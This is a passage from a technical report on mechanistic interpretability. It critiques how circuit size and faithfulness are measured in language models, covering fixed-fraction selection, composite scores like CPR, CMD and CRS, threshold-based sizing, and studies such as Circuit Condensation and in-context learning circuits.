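- Minimality: removing an edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge does. To get edges that are probably irrelevant, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its new edges.

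"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" tested six published circuits against three criteria, including minimality. The two circuits built into models by hand fitted the criteria well. Of the four discovered in trained models, the one for repeated sequences passed two of the three tests, and the one for Python documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the discovered circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

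Passing these tests is limited evidence that a circuit is good. The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit is good, so a circuit can pass because the sample was too small to show otherwise. The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a circuit that is severely overconfident on half the prompts and severely underconfident on the other half would pass. The minimality test removes edges one at a time, so both v₂ and v₃ in the toy model would pass it.

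Papers from 2026 use a simpler control: a random set of components the same size as the circuit. *Circuit Condensation* compares removing each circuit from the model with removing the same number of random edges. The table gives median accuracy over eight models.

| Task | Nothing removed | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
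| Repeated sequences | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Random edges are easy to outperform, because most edges in a model do nothing for a given task. The paper also has a harder control, which swaps every head that feeds directly into the output for another head from the same layer. Median accuracy fell by 0.62, and 30 of 32 circuits did no better than guessing. This is better evidence that the circuits depend on particular heads.

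### A behaviour spread over many heads

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn from examples in a prompt. Each example is a short sentence followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" for a sentence about a pleasant evening and "bar" for one about a bad meal, and the model has to label a new sentence. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

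By their account, heads in the middle layers record the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. Reader heads in later layers find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. Brake heads make the most recent label less likely to be predicted, which stops the model from favouring recent examples.

Qwen3-4B has about 90 readers, and removing any one of them lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing 20 of them together lowered it by 0.74, whereas removing 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 for random heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any single head in the later layers changed the margin by at most about 0.12 nats, but removing the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90, so testing heads individually would have missed the brakes.

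Gao and Gao therefore describe the readers and brakes as populations instead of listing a minimal set. They argue that the model needs many heads because none directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats takes at least seven. This doesn't explain why there are 90. They also removed 17 of 20 readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four. With one set of labels, the margin was still 0.46 nats below normal, compared with 0.89 below without the multiplication. The removed heads must have carried something that the remaining three lacked. Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the computation across so many heads.

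Their results don't rule out a smaller circuit. Removing one head at a time also has little effect when heads are redundant, and they did not run Wang and colleagues' test, which removes other heads first. Some steps are quite concentrated in a few heads. When they changed the class of the new sentence, two heads carried 40% of the effect on the answer.

One test checked whether the named heads were sufficient. Keeping 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. Keeping 189 heads, or 16% of the total, raised the margin by 0.89 nats from a normal value of about 0.55, while keeping a random set of the same size lowered it by 0.64. The 189 heads did far better than the random set, but a circuit that more than doubles the margin is not faithful to the model. The test also ablated heads only at the final position, so every head still ran on the examples.

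Random sets of heads helped them catch a flawed version of this test. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text, the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79 with an earlier set of named heads kept, −0.83 with random heads kept and −0.82 with none kept. This ablation destroyed the behaviour whichever heads they kept, but without the controls they might have concluded that the circuit was wrong.

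### Units of size

The heads needed for in-context learning also vary with the model and the prompts. Gao and Gao added 110 of the 189 heads to the set only after using meaningful words such as "animal" and "food" as labels. In four Qwen3 models, the share of the margin that depended on the largest single reader fell from 22% at 0.6 billion parameters to 15% at 8 billion. Compressibility therefore depends on both the model and the behaviour, and any figure for it also depends on what researchers count.

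For example, suppose a circuit in GPT-2 Small is a single chain with one head in each of six layers. The chain also passes through the MLP block in one of those layers, and only 30 of that block's neurons matter.

| Unit | In the circuit | In the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Attention heads | 6 | 144 | 4.2% |
| MLP neurons | 30 | 36,864 | 0.08% |
| Edges | 8 | 32,491 | 0.02% |

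All four percentages are correct, but this circuit can be compared with another only if both are measured in the same unit. The percentage for Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit also depends on the unit, since the circuit contains 1.1% of head-position pairs but 18% of heads.

The measured size of a circuit also depends on what counts as an edge. *Circuit Condensation* counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 Small because it treats all the attention inputs in a layer as one destination. The count of 32,491 separates these inputs by head and by type (query, key or value), so one edge into an attention layer becomes 36. The IOI circuit in *Circuit Condensation* has 58 edges (2.8% of its graph) and 24 heads (17%). About 17 of the edges lead straight to the output. In the finer graph, the same circuit would have between 58 and nearly 1,500 edges (0.2% to 4.6%), depending on how many of the others lead into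 attention layers. In a separate run that treated each layer's attention as one component, the IOI circuit had 13 of 325 edges (4%).

Measuring circuit size as a percentage of a model's edges also makes large models look more compressible. Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small, but the paper's circuits for the two models have roughly the same number of edges. The median circuit contains 7.5% of the edges in GPT-2 Small and 0.37% of those in Qwen3-4B, largely because Qwen3-4B has more edges in total.

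Mueller and colleagues' benchmark converts all components to edges so that researchers can compare circuits made of different parts. Arad and colleagues give the formula for this weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ_{(u,v)∈C} |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

The sum runs over the circuit's edges. N_u is the set of neurons in component u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. A "neuron" here is one dimension of any vector inside the model, so the output of a head in GPT-2 Small has 768 neurons. An edge counts as 1 if the circuit keeps all the neurons of the component the edge comes from, and as 0.25 if the circuit keeps a quarter of them. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. The benchmark then divides the total by the number of edges in the model.

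This makes early components add more to a circuit's size than late ones. A head in GPT-2 Small's first layer has 409 outgoing edges, but a head in its last layer has only two, to that layer's MLP block and to the output. Ten first-layer heads count as 12.6% of the model and ten last-layer heads as 0.06%. That is reasonable if size is meant to measure how many connections someone would have to examine, but less so if it is meant to measure how much of the model performs the task.

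### Training a model to have smaller circuits

Most researchers treat the model as fixed and look for the smallest circuit in it. *Circuit Condensation* instead adjusts the model so that a behaviour needs fewer edges. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's calculations. Weight-sparse models take this idea further by keeping most weights at zero from the start of training.

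Each round scores the remaining edges with EAP-IG and removes the lowest-scoring 30%. The procedure then trains the adapter for up to 500 steps to minimize the KL divergence between the original model and the circuit. It accepts the round only if the accuracy of the circuit and of the full adapted model stay within 0.05 of their starting levels and perplexity on a separate set of 320 prompts rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

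The paper tested this on four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. Condensed circuits were smaller than EAP-IG circuits from the unmodified model in 30 of 32 cases, by a geometric mean factor of 8.1. The factor was about 18 for IOI and repeated sequences, 5.1 for subject-verb agreement and 2.7 for Python documentation. The same search without the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times as large as the condensed ones, so most of the gain comes from changing the model. But the comparison leaves out Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues found to give much smaller circuits than competing methods on IOI, so the advantage over the best available search could be smaller.

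In the 19 runs where the circuit had at most 13 edges, the paper tested every subset of the circuit. Eleven of these circuits had no smaller faithful subset, which makes them subset-minimal. The worst of the others had 12 edges when 3 of them were enough to be faithful. Because these tests only cover subsets of each circuit, they can't show that a circuit is cardinally minimal, meaning that no faithful circuit in the model has fewer edges.

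The adapted models lost some general ability. With nothing ablated, median perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 9%, and in the worst case by about 70%. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The 5% limit evidently didn't protect performance on text outside the 320 prompts.

The circuits' outputs stay fairly close to the original models' outputs. The median KL divergence is 0.215 nats, so the circuit gives a typical token about 81% of the probability that the original model does. The two choose the same answer on 96.5% of test prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the divergence is 0.056 nats, compared with 0.50 for an equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model. This comparison favours the condensed circuit, because its adapter was trained to reduce this divergence.

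Some evidence also suggests that condensation uses connections that were already important. In the median case, all the condensed circuit's edges appear in the larger EAP-IG circuit from the original model, compared with 8% expected by chance. But an experiment on IOI suggests that some edges carry different information after training. The experiment altered the signal that steers the name movers away from one of the names. The answer changed as Wang and colleagues' account predicts in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% for the original model, which the account was meant to describe.

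The condensed circuit also omits 9 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, including three of the eight backup name movers. The paper says it describes the adapted model, which is the safer interpretation. The paper does not report the most direct check, running the same edges with the adapter switched off.

Training the adapter and the edge masks together produced a circuit with 5 edges that met the same accuracy and perplexity limits, so 58 edges is not a natural limit for IOI in GPT-2 Small. In the original model, EAP-IG needed 256 edges to match the condensed circuit's accuracy. Of these three figures, only 256 is an estimate of how many edges the behaviour needs in GPT-2 Small itself, and it is an upper bound.

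## Problems with fixed-fraction selection and composite scores

Researchers using fixed-fraction selection keep the same share of components every time, such as the top 5% of edges or a quarter of the layers, rather than searching for the smallest faithful circuit. This is quick and makes some comparisons fairer. If two methods each keep 5% of a model's edges, the one with the more faithful circuit has selected better edges. But because researchers choose the circuit's size in advance, that size can't show how much of the model a behaviour needs.

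### Averaging faithfulness and size

Suppose a researcher always keeps 3 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and defines minimality as 1 minus the share kept. Minimality is then 0.75 for indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and Wikipedia text, even if the three layers are picked at random. The researcher could calculate these values without running the model, so the equal scores are not evidence that the behaviours are equally compact.

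Averaging this number with others makes the problem harder to see. In a constructed example, the researcher reports minimality and compressibility as separate measures, computes both as 1 minus size, and averages them with faithfulness, F:

(F + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.5 + F/3

A circuit with zero faithfulness still gets a composite score of 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one gets only 0.83. Circuits with faithfulness of 0.9 and 0.6 have composite scores just 0.1 apart. The composite ranks circuits in the same order as faithfulness alone, so the two size terms add no information and make large differences in faithfulness look small.

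If circuit size can vary, the average is no longer just a rescaled F, but it hides the trade-off between faithfulness and size. For example, if the score is the mean of F and 1 minus size, a circuit with faithfulness 0.9 that uses 60% of the model scores (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. A circuit with faithfulness 0.5 that uses 20% of the model scores (0.5 + 0.8)/2, which is also 0.65. The score doesn't show that the first circuit leaves a researcher with more than half the model to explain, or that the second misses half the behaviour. By the same formula, the full model and the empty circuit both score 0.5.

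The average also gives one percentage point of size the same weight as 0.01 of faithfulness, which is arbitrary. With this weighting, size barely affects the scores of small circuits. If faithfulness stays at 0.85, making a circuit ten times smaller, from 1% of the model to 0.1%, raises the score only from 0.92 to 0.9245. Raising faithfulness by 0.009 would have the same effect. The score also depends on the unit used to measure size. The six-head chain in the previous section occupies 50% of GPT-2 Small's layers but 0.02% of its edges, so its size term could be 0.50 or 0.9998.

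### The same fraction for ten tasks

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, October 2026) shows how keeping a fixed fraction of edges affects real circuits. The researchers asked whether language models handle language and arithmetic with separate parts, as human brains largely seem to. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, with 500 pairs of original and counterfactual prompts per task. For their main results, they kept the 2.5% of edges with the highest absolute scores.

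Circuits of this size were much more faithful on some tasks than on others. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model:

| Task | Faithfulness of the task's own circuit |
|---|---|
| Calculate "2 × 1 + 3" | 0.60 |
| Calculate the same expression written in words | 0.57 |
| Say which part of an expression to calculate first | 0.57 |
| Find the main word of a phrase | 0.69 |
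| Name the category that roses belong to | 0.94 |
| Spell out an expression in words without calculating it | 0.98 |
| Turn a spelled-out expression into numerals | 0.99 |
| Solve a school maths problem | 0.99 |
| Choose between "he" and "she" | 1.01 |
| Choose between "is" and "are" | 1.13 |

A circuit with 2.5% of the edges is too small to reproduce calculation, but it may be larger than necessary for spelling out an expression. This mismatch would be harder to notice in a dataset that mixes several tasks, where a single fraction, such as 5%, is used for all of them.

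Kisako and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. They also measured cross-task faithfulness by running the model on one task with only the circuit they had found for another.

When each circuit kept 2.5% of edges, overlap was generally low, but it was relatively high between the two calculation tasks and between the two tasks that convert expressions from one form to the other. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for calculating with numerals scored 0.53 on the version in words, close to the 0.57 scored by that task's own circuit. The numeral circuit scored between −0.01 and 0.07 on choosing verbs, choosing pronouns and naming categories. The separation was less complete in the other direction, where the circuits for those three tasks scored 0.23 to 0.29 on calculation. The circuits for the two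 parsing tasks, finding the main word of a phrase and finding the first term to calculate, each scored less than 0.2 on the other task, even though both tasks depend on how parts of an expression group together. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the models handle language and arithmetic with largely separate circuits.

The fixed fraction makes this conclusion uncertain. The calculation circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.60 on its own task, so it may be missing the edges that arithmetic shares with language. To check whether their results depended on circuit size, Kisako and colleagues repeated the analysis for Qwen3-8B with 5% of edges, and again with an adaptive size, using the smallest circuit whose faithfulness on its own task exceeded 0.85.

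The separation between language and arithmetic was broadly similar at 5% and, if anything, clearer with the adaptive size. The adaptive result is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion because it no longer relies on calculation circuits that miss much of their own task, but it comes from only one of the five models.

The results for spelling out expressions did change with the adaptive size. At 2.5%, the spelling-out circuit scored 0.48 on calculation, 80% of the calculation circuit's own score, which could suggest that spelling out "2 × 1 + 3" uses most of the machinery for working out the answer. With the adaptive size, scores on other tasks fell, especially for the circuits for the two conversion tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the 2.5% circuits had included edges those tasks didn't need. Some groupings of similar tasks also changed, as did how closely spelling out expressions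 resembled solving maths problems.

Part of this drop may come from how the scores are scaled. For the fixed fractions, Kisako and colleagues divide each cross-task score by the score of the target task's own circuit. The spelling-out circuit's 0.48 on the calculation task, divided by the calculation circuit's 0.60, gives 0.80. Once the calculation circuit scores at least 0.85, the same 0.48 becomes at most 0.56, so the scaled score falls even if the spelling-out circuit hasn't changed. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for finding the first term to calculate scores only 0.24 on its own task, and the circuit for naming categories scores 0.26 on that task. The category circuit's scaled score is therefore 108%, although both circuits perform poorly. Kisako and colleagues warn that small denominators can have this effect, and they publish the unscaled values for the 2.5% circuits.

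### Measuring the area under the faithfulness curve

Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a single size by testing each method at many. Their argument is that an arbitrary cut-off should not decide which discovery method is better, since one method could win at 1% of edges and lose at 10%. They therefore plot a faithfulness curve, with the share of edges k on the horizontal axis and the circuit's normalized logit difference f(C_k) on the vertical axis, and measure two areas:

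CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. In the shared-task results earlier in this report, CPR measures how strongly circuits perform a task, and CMD measures how closely their behavior matches the full model's.

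CPR is meant for researchers who want to find the parts of a model that help it do a task, so a circuit that outperforms the model scores higher. CMD is meant for researchers who want to explain everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt its performance, so any performance above the model's counts as an error.

To estimate the areas, the benchmark tests circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges and joins the ten points with straight lines. This gives even useless methods some credit. If a method recovers nothing with half of the edges, its curve is at 0 when k is 50% but must reach 1 when k is 100%, because the circuit is then the whole model. The area under the straight line between those points is 0.25. Random circuits have CPR scores of 0.25 to 0.32 and CMD scores of 0.68 to 0.75. Mueller and colleagues say that their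 approach is mainly useful for comparing methods, and that nobody can predict the best or worst possible score in a realistic model.

CPR and CMD also combine faithfulness with size, but they are better than the constructed averages because size varies. Their main weakness is that they weight every percentage point of size equally. Suppose one method's faithfulness rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to 1% of the edges, then stays at 1. Its CPR is 1 − 0.01/2 = 0.995. Another method's faithfulness rises in the same way but doesn't reach 1 until 10% of the edges, giving a CPR of 1 − 0.10/2 = 0.950. A researcher would have ten times as many edges to study with the second method, yet the scores differ by less than 5%.

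Rounding can hide such differences. With curves of this shape, CMD is half the size at which the circuit becomes fully faithful. If one method needed 0.2% of the edges and another needed 0.8%, their CMD scores would be 0.001 and 0.004, and both would appear as 0.00 in a table with two decimal places. On arithmetic in Llama 3.1, EAP-IG scores 0.00 and plain EAP scores 0.01. Both methods do well, but we can't tell from these scores how many edges either one needs. Ranking two models by area can even give the opposite order from ranking them by the circuit size at which each reaches a stated faithfulness.

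The benchmark's public leaderboard merges the scores further. It shows a separate result for each model and task, a plain average, and a "Score" column. To keep tasks with large values from dominating, "Score" applies the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to each result x before averaging. CMD can't be negative, so its transformed value is never below 0.5. A perfect CMD of 0 becomes 0.50 and a random circuit's 0.75 becomes 0.68, so almost the whole useful range fits into less than a fifth of the scale.

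### Giving small circuits more weight

One proposed solution is to measure size on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.1% to 1% of the model counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. The circuit recognition score (CRS), which Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Slaying the Hydra*, does this with a weighted average:

CRS = Σ_j w_j min(1, h(ℓ_j)) / Σ_j w_j

Here ℓ_j is a circuit size, h(ℓ_j) is the height of the curve at that size, and w_j depends on the distance between neighbouring sizes on the logarithmic scale. The "min" caps the curve at 1, so a circuit gets no extra credit for outperforming the model. For faithfulness, CRS uses the benchmark's ten sizes, though as shares of the attention heads in the paper's main experiments. The resulting weights are very different from those in CPR and CMD:

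| Circuit sizes | Weight in CPR and CMD | Weight in CRS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% | 1.4% | 39% |
| 2%, 5% and 10% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 20% and 50% | 60% | 21% |
| 100% | 25% | 9% |

Circuits with up to 1% of the edges hardly affect CPR and CMD, even though they are the easiest for a person to study. A quarter of the weight goes to the full model, which always has a faithfulness of 1. With CRS, the two methods in the constructed example score 0.78 and 0.49 instead of 0.995 and 0.950.

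The choice of score also reverses the comparison between two faithfulness curves that Vaidyanathan and colleagues plot for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In one, circuits recover the behaviour from the smallest size onward. The other stays at zero until the circuit has about 1% of the heads, then rises above 1.

| Score (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
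| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

CRS suits someone who wants a small circuit, but because it caps the curve at 1, a circuit that greatly exaggerates the model's preference can score as well as one that matches it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare their discovery method, JuntaLearner, with a competitor, Matryoshka Attribution, on twelve pairings of a model and a task from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Matryoshka Attribution has the better faithfulness by both CPR and CRS, but its average CMD is 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Its circuits overshoot so much that they are further from the model, on average, than Mueller and colleagues' random edge circuits, which have a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75.

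A logarithmic scale can also give a lot of weight to circuit sizes that hardly differ. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so 1% of them is fewer than two heads. When the components are heads, the four smallest sizes on the grid each amount to one or two heads at most, yet they carry 39% of the weight. This is reasonable if a single head can do the task, but if a behaviour needs at least ten heads working together, much of the score depends on circuits too small to succeed.

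CRS comes from a paper promoting a discovery method, JuntaLearner, but the score doesn't give that method a large advantage on faithfulness. On the main set of fifteen pairings, JuntaLearner's average CRS for faithfulness is 0.61 when the settings are chosen to maximize CRS for each pairing. With one choice of settings per model, the average is 0.59, the same as for ranking heads by exact patching.

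Most of JuntaLearner's advantage is on two other measures, which the paper calls kill and net. Kill is the damage to a task from patching the circuit itself, as a share of the damage from patching every head. Net is kill, capped at 1, minus the average damage to other tasks. Net is therefore another composite score. A circuit with a kill of 0.9 and average damage of 0.5 to other tasks has the same net score, 0.4, as a circuit with a kill of 0.4 and no damage to other tasks. Reporting kill as well shows the difference. In Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG matches the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score is negative on three, partly because it tends to choose the same heads for every task.

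Adding up areas for different measures can also hide such differences. The CPR-style areas for faithfulness, kill and net sum to 41.1 and 41.2 for the tuned JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution. The totals are nearly equal because Matryoshka Attribution's lead on faithfulness offsets JuntaLearner's combined lead on kill and net. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the methods have different training goals. Matryoshka Attribution patches everything outside the circuit, as faithfulness tests do, whereas JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself. They recommend reporting several measures and several summaries of each curve.

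### Edges with negative effects

Mueller and colleagues designed CMD to favour methods that find both helpful edges and edges with negative effects. They therefore rank edges by absolute score for CMD and by signed score for CPR.

Ranking by absolute score can make small circuits less faithful, however. Suppose a model has four edges that add 3, 3, 3 and −4 to the logit difference, so that the full model's is 5 and the empty circuit's is 0. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits built from each ranking:

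| Edges kept | Ranked by absolute score | Ranked by signed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The negative edge is added first because it has the largest absolute score, before the positive edges that outweigh it in the full model. Circuits of one or two edges therefore favour the wrong answer, and their faithfulness is far from 1. With three edges, the signed ranking is further from 1 because it leaves out the negative edge, which offsets the positive ones. CMD counts shortfalls and overshoots equally, so it penalizes a circuit whose balance of positive and negative edges is wrong for its size, rather than negative edges as such.

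Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, respond with the positive-negative ratio rule. To build a circuit of k edges with a ratio of 0.6, they take the top 0.6k edges by signed score, then fill the remaining places by absolute score. The edges added in the second step can have either sign, so the ratio is a minimum share of positive edges. They choose the ratio separately for each model and task.

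On validation data, the rule improved CMD on three of six model-task pairs. The largest proportional improvement was for IOI in GPT-2 Small, where CMD fell from 0.041 to 0.022. On the public test data, Nikankin and colleagues combined the rule with integer linear programming in place of greedy selection. The combination beat the greedy baseline on four of six pairs, by at most 0.003, and did worse on the other two, by 0.003 and 0.010. Its average CMD was slightly worse than the baseline's.

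The ratio may not have caused even the four small improvements. On the validation data for those four pairings, integer programming had exactly the same CMD with and without the rule. The rule changed the result only on the two pairings that later did worse than the baseline on the test data. It is still plausible that absolute ranking can select too many negative edges, but this evidence gives little reason to expect a fixed ratio to solve the problem. A fixed ratio also has a weakness similar to that of a fixed fraction, since the right balance could vary with the circuit's size and the task.

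Another of their experiments tested the effect of filtering out edges with inconsistent scores. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible EAP-IG scores had scores that changed sign across ten samples of prompts. The filter improved CPR on all six validation pairings but made CMD worse on four. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Whether the filter helps depends on whether the aim is a circuit that performs strongly or one that behaves like the model.

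A method can also lead on CPR without leading on CMD. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. GIM changes the gradient calculation in EAP to account for components that compensate for each other. It beat EAP-IG on CPR in all eleven pairings, averaging 2.13 to EAP-IG's 1.56, but was only about as good on CMD. Edin and colleagues call GIM more faithful than other methods based on its CPR. However, circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 2.13 is evidence of stronger performance on the tasks but little evidence of closeness to the model.

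Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at distinguishing positive edges from negative ones, and that this advantage disappears when the benchmark ranks edges by absolute score for CMD. This is plausible but hard to confirm from the CPR and CMD scores alone, because they measure different areas on different sets of circuits. Computing both areas for both rankings would show how much of the gap comes from the ranking.

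## Reporting circuit size at a fixed faithfulness threshold

Instead of fixing a circuit's size and measuring its faithfulness, researchers can fix the faithfulness and measure the size. If F(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit made from the top k components in a ranking, the size at threshold τ is

k*(τ) = min {k : F(k) ≥ τ}

This is the smallest size at which faithfulness reaches τ. For KL divergence, where lower is better, the condition is an upper limit ε in nats:

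k*(ε) = min {k : KL(M ‖ C_k) ≤ ε}

The two versions can give different results. The circuit in the earlier example matched the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" but usually continued with "the". It would pass any threshold up to 1 on the normalized logit difference but fail a KL divergence threshold of 0.1 nats, because its divergence was 0.33 nats.

### Measuring the size

Researchers first rank the components on the discovery corpus. They then build circuits of increasing size from the ranking, measure each circuit's faithfulness on separate texts, and record the first size that meets the threshold.

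Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, used a fixed faithfulness threshold to study how language models detect arithmetic mistakes. Their prompts gave a short word problem and a solution, and asked whether the solution was valid. Some solutions contained a wrong sum, such as "5 + 8 = 16", and others a correct sum followed by the wrong final answer. For each of eight sentence templates, they ranked edges by edge attribution patching on 5,000 pairs of prompts and used another 1,000 pairs to choose the circuit's size. They started with the top 100 edges, added 20 at a time, and stopped at the first circuit whose faithfulness was between 99% and 101%.

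Using separate prompts for the second step prevents a circuit from scoring well just because it fits the prompts that produced the ranking. But the search also fits the 1,000 pairs slightly, because each extra size tested is another chance for a circuit to land in the required range by luck. A third set of prompts would give a fairer estimate of the chosen circuit's faithfulness.

Increasing the size in steps of 20 edges is too slow for circuits with many thousands, so researchers often roughly double it each time. If a circuit of 1,000 edges fails and one of 2,000 passes, the curve crosses the threshold somewhere above 1,000 and no higher than 2,000. Reporting only "2,000" hides this uncertainty. Two models listed at 1,000 and 2,000 edges might need 1,000 and 1,001, and two models both listed at 2,000 might differ by a factor of almost two. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the interval,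 and they can narrow it by testing a few more sizes inside it.

### Why the result is an upper bound

The smallest faithful circuit may be smaller than the size at threshold, because the search only tests circuits built from one ranking. For example, Bertolazzi and colleagues used a search that could not return a circuit with fewer than 100 edges. For wrong final answers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, they then kept only the edges that appeared in all eight templates' circuits. The remaining 53 edges were still almost perfectly faithful on average, so at least 47 edges in each template's circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

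Comparing models by an upper bound on circuit size can be misleading if the bound is looser for one model than for the other. If the ranking method works well in one model and badly in another, the second will seem to need a larger circuit even if the smallest faithful circuits are the same size. Repeating the comparison with a different ranking method would help rule this out.

### Curves that fall or go above 1

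The definition uses the first size that passes, but a larger circuit can fail again if the added components lower the right answer's logit. A stricter rule is to use the smallest tested size that passes and for which every larger tested size also passes. If the two rules give different sizes, the first pass may have been partly due to chance.

A one-sided threshold also accepts circuits that exaggerate the model's preference. The four-edge model in the previous section, with effects of 3, 3, 3 and −4, has faithfulness scores of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.0 when researchers add edges by signed score. With τ = 0.85, two edges are enough, although that circuit overshoots by 20%. The solution is a two-sided band:

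|F(k) − 1| ≤ δ

With δ = 0.15, the circuit needs all four edges. Bertolazzi and colleagues' range of 99% to 101% is a band with δ = 0.01. KL divergence doesn't need a band, since it increases when the circuit exaggerates the model's preference as well as when it understates it.

A band can still accept the wrong circuit. If faithfulness rises through 1 on its way to 1.8, the first circuit inside the band qualifies only because faithfulness is crossing 1 at that size, and the stricter rule would reject it. Faithfulness can also skip over a narrow band, for example by jumping from 0.97 to 1.04 between two tested sizes. With a band of any width, opposite errors on different prompts can average out to a faithfulness close to 1.

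### Comparing circuits at equal faithfulness

Circuit sizes are comparable only at equal faithfulness, which is the argument for fixing a threshold. Suppose one task's circuit has 500 edges and a faithfulness of 0.6, and another's has 2,000 edges and a faithfulness of 0.95. The second task may need more of the model, or its circuit may be larger because it is more complete. If both circuits had just reached 0.9, a difference in size would suggest that one task needs more of the model. The same applies to comparisons between models or corpora, so sizes measured at unequal KL, like those of some Pythia circuits in the next section, don't show which is more compressible. Everything else that affects size also has to match, including the unit, the ranking method and the ablation.

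Several studies have used thresholds to choose circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person, as in "The bridge was inspected by the", or a thing, as in "The bridge was flooded by the". *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studies ESM-3, a model trained on proteins, which can fill in a missing amino acid by finding another copy of the surrounding sequence. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies two models that accept both speech and text.

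| Study | Faithfulness required | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Above 80% | 20% of components in Qwen2-Audio, 10% in Ultravox |
| Punzo and colleagues | At least 85% | 1.74% of edges in Qwen 3 4B, 7–13% in three other models |
| Pomerants and colleagues | Above 85% | About 14% of components for identical repeats, 17% for approximate ones |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | 99–101% | 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total |

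In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) required at least 80% faithfulness and used the threshold only to select circuits. They wanted to know whether models use the same components for facts about gender, such as "woman" going with "she", and for stereotypes, such as "nurse" going with "she". Kisako and colleagues' adaptive circuits, which had to exceed 0.85, served a similar purpose.

Pomerants and colleagues make the most direct use of circuit size as a finding. Their two circuits come from the same model, use the same units and just exceed the same threshold, and the scores are averages over five samples of sequences. They infer that ESM-3 needs additional components when the two copies of a sequence have diverged through mutation. Cross-task tests support this, because the circuit for approximate repeats also works on identical ones, but the circuits for identical repeats don't fully work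 on approximate ones. The approximate-repeat circuit scores above 1.0 on identical repeats, but that score is relative to the identical-repeat circuit, so it doesn't mean the circuit outperforms the full model.

In Punzo and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 4B has a much smaller circuit than Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, and the difference isn't explained by parameter count, which is similar across the three. The models are hard to compare, though, because the researchers kept only the prompts that each model handled correctly and by a clear margin. Each model was therefore tested on a different set of prompts, and Qwen's may have been easier to handle with few edges. Within each model, circuit size seems stable. Circuits found from three samples of discovery prompts reached the same faithfulness at the same size, and random circuits of that size scored more than 85 percentage points lower.

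Cho and colleagues took their two sizes from a grid, so the real difference could be larger or smaller than a factor of two. They also found that speech circuits were generally less faithful than text circuits of the same size, which suggests that speech would need a larger circuit to reach the same threshold.

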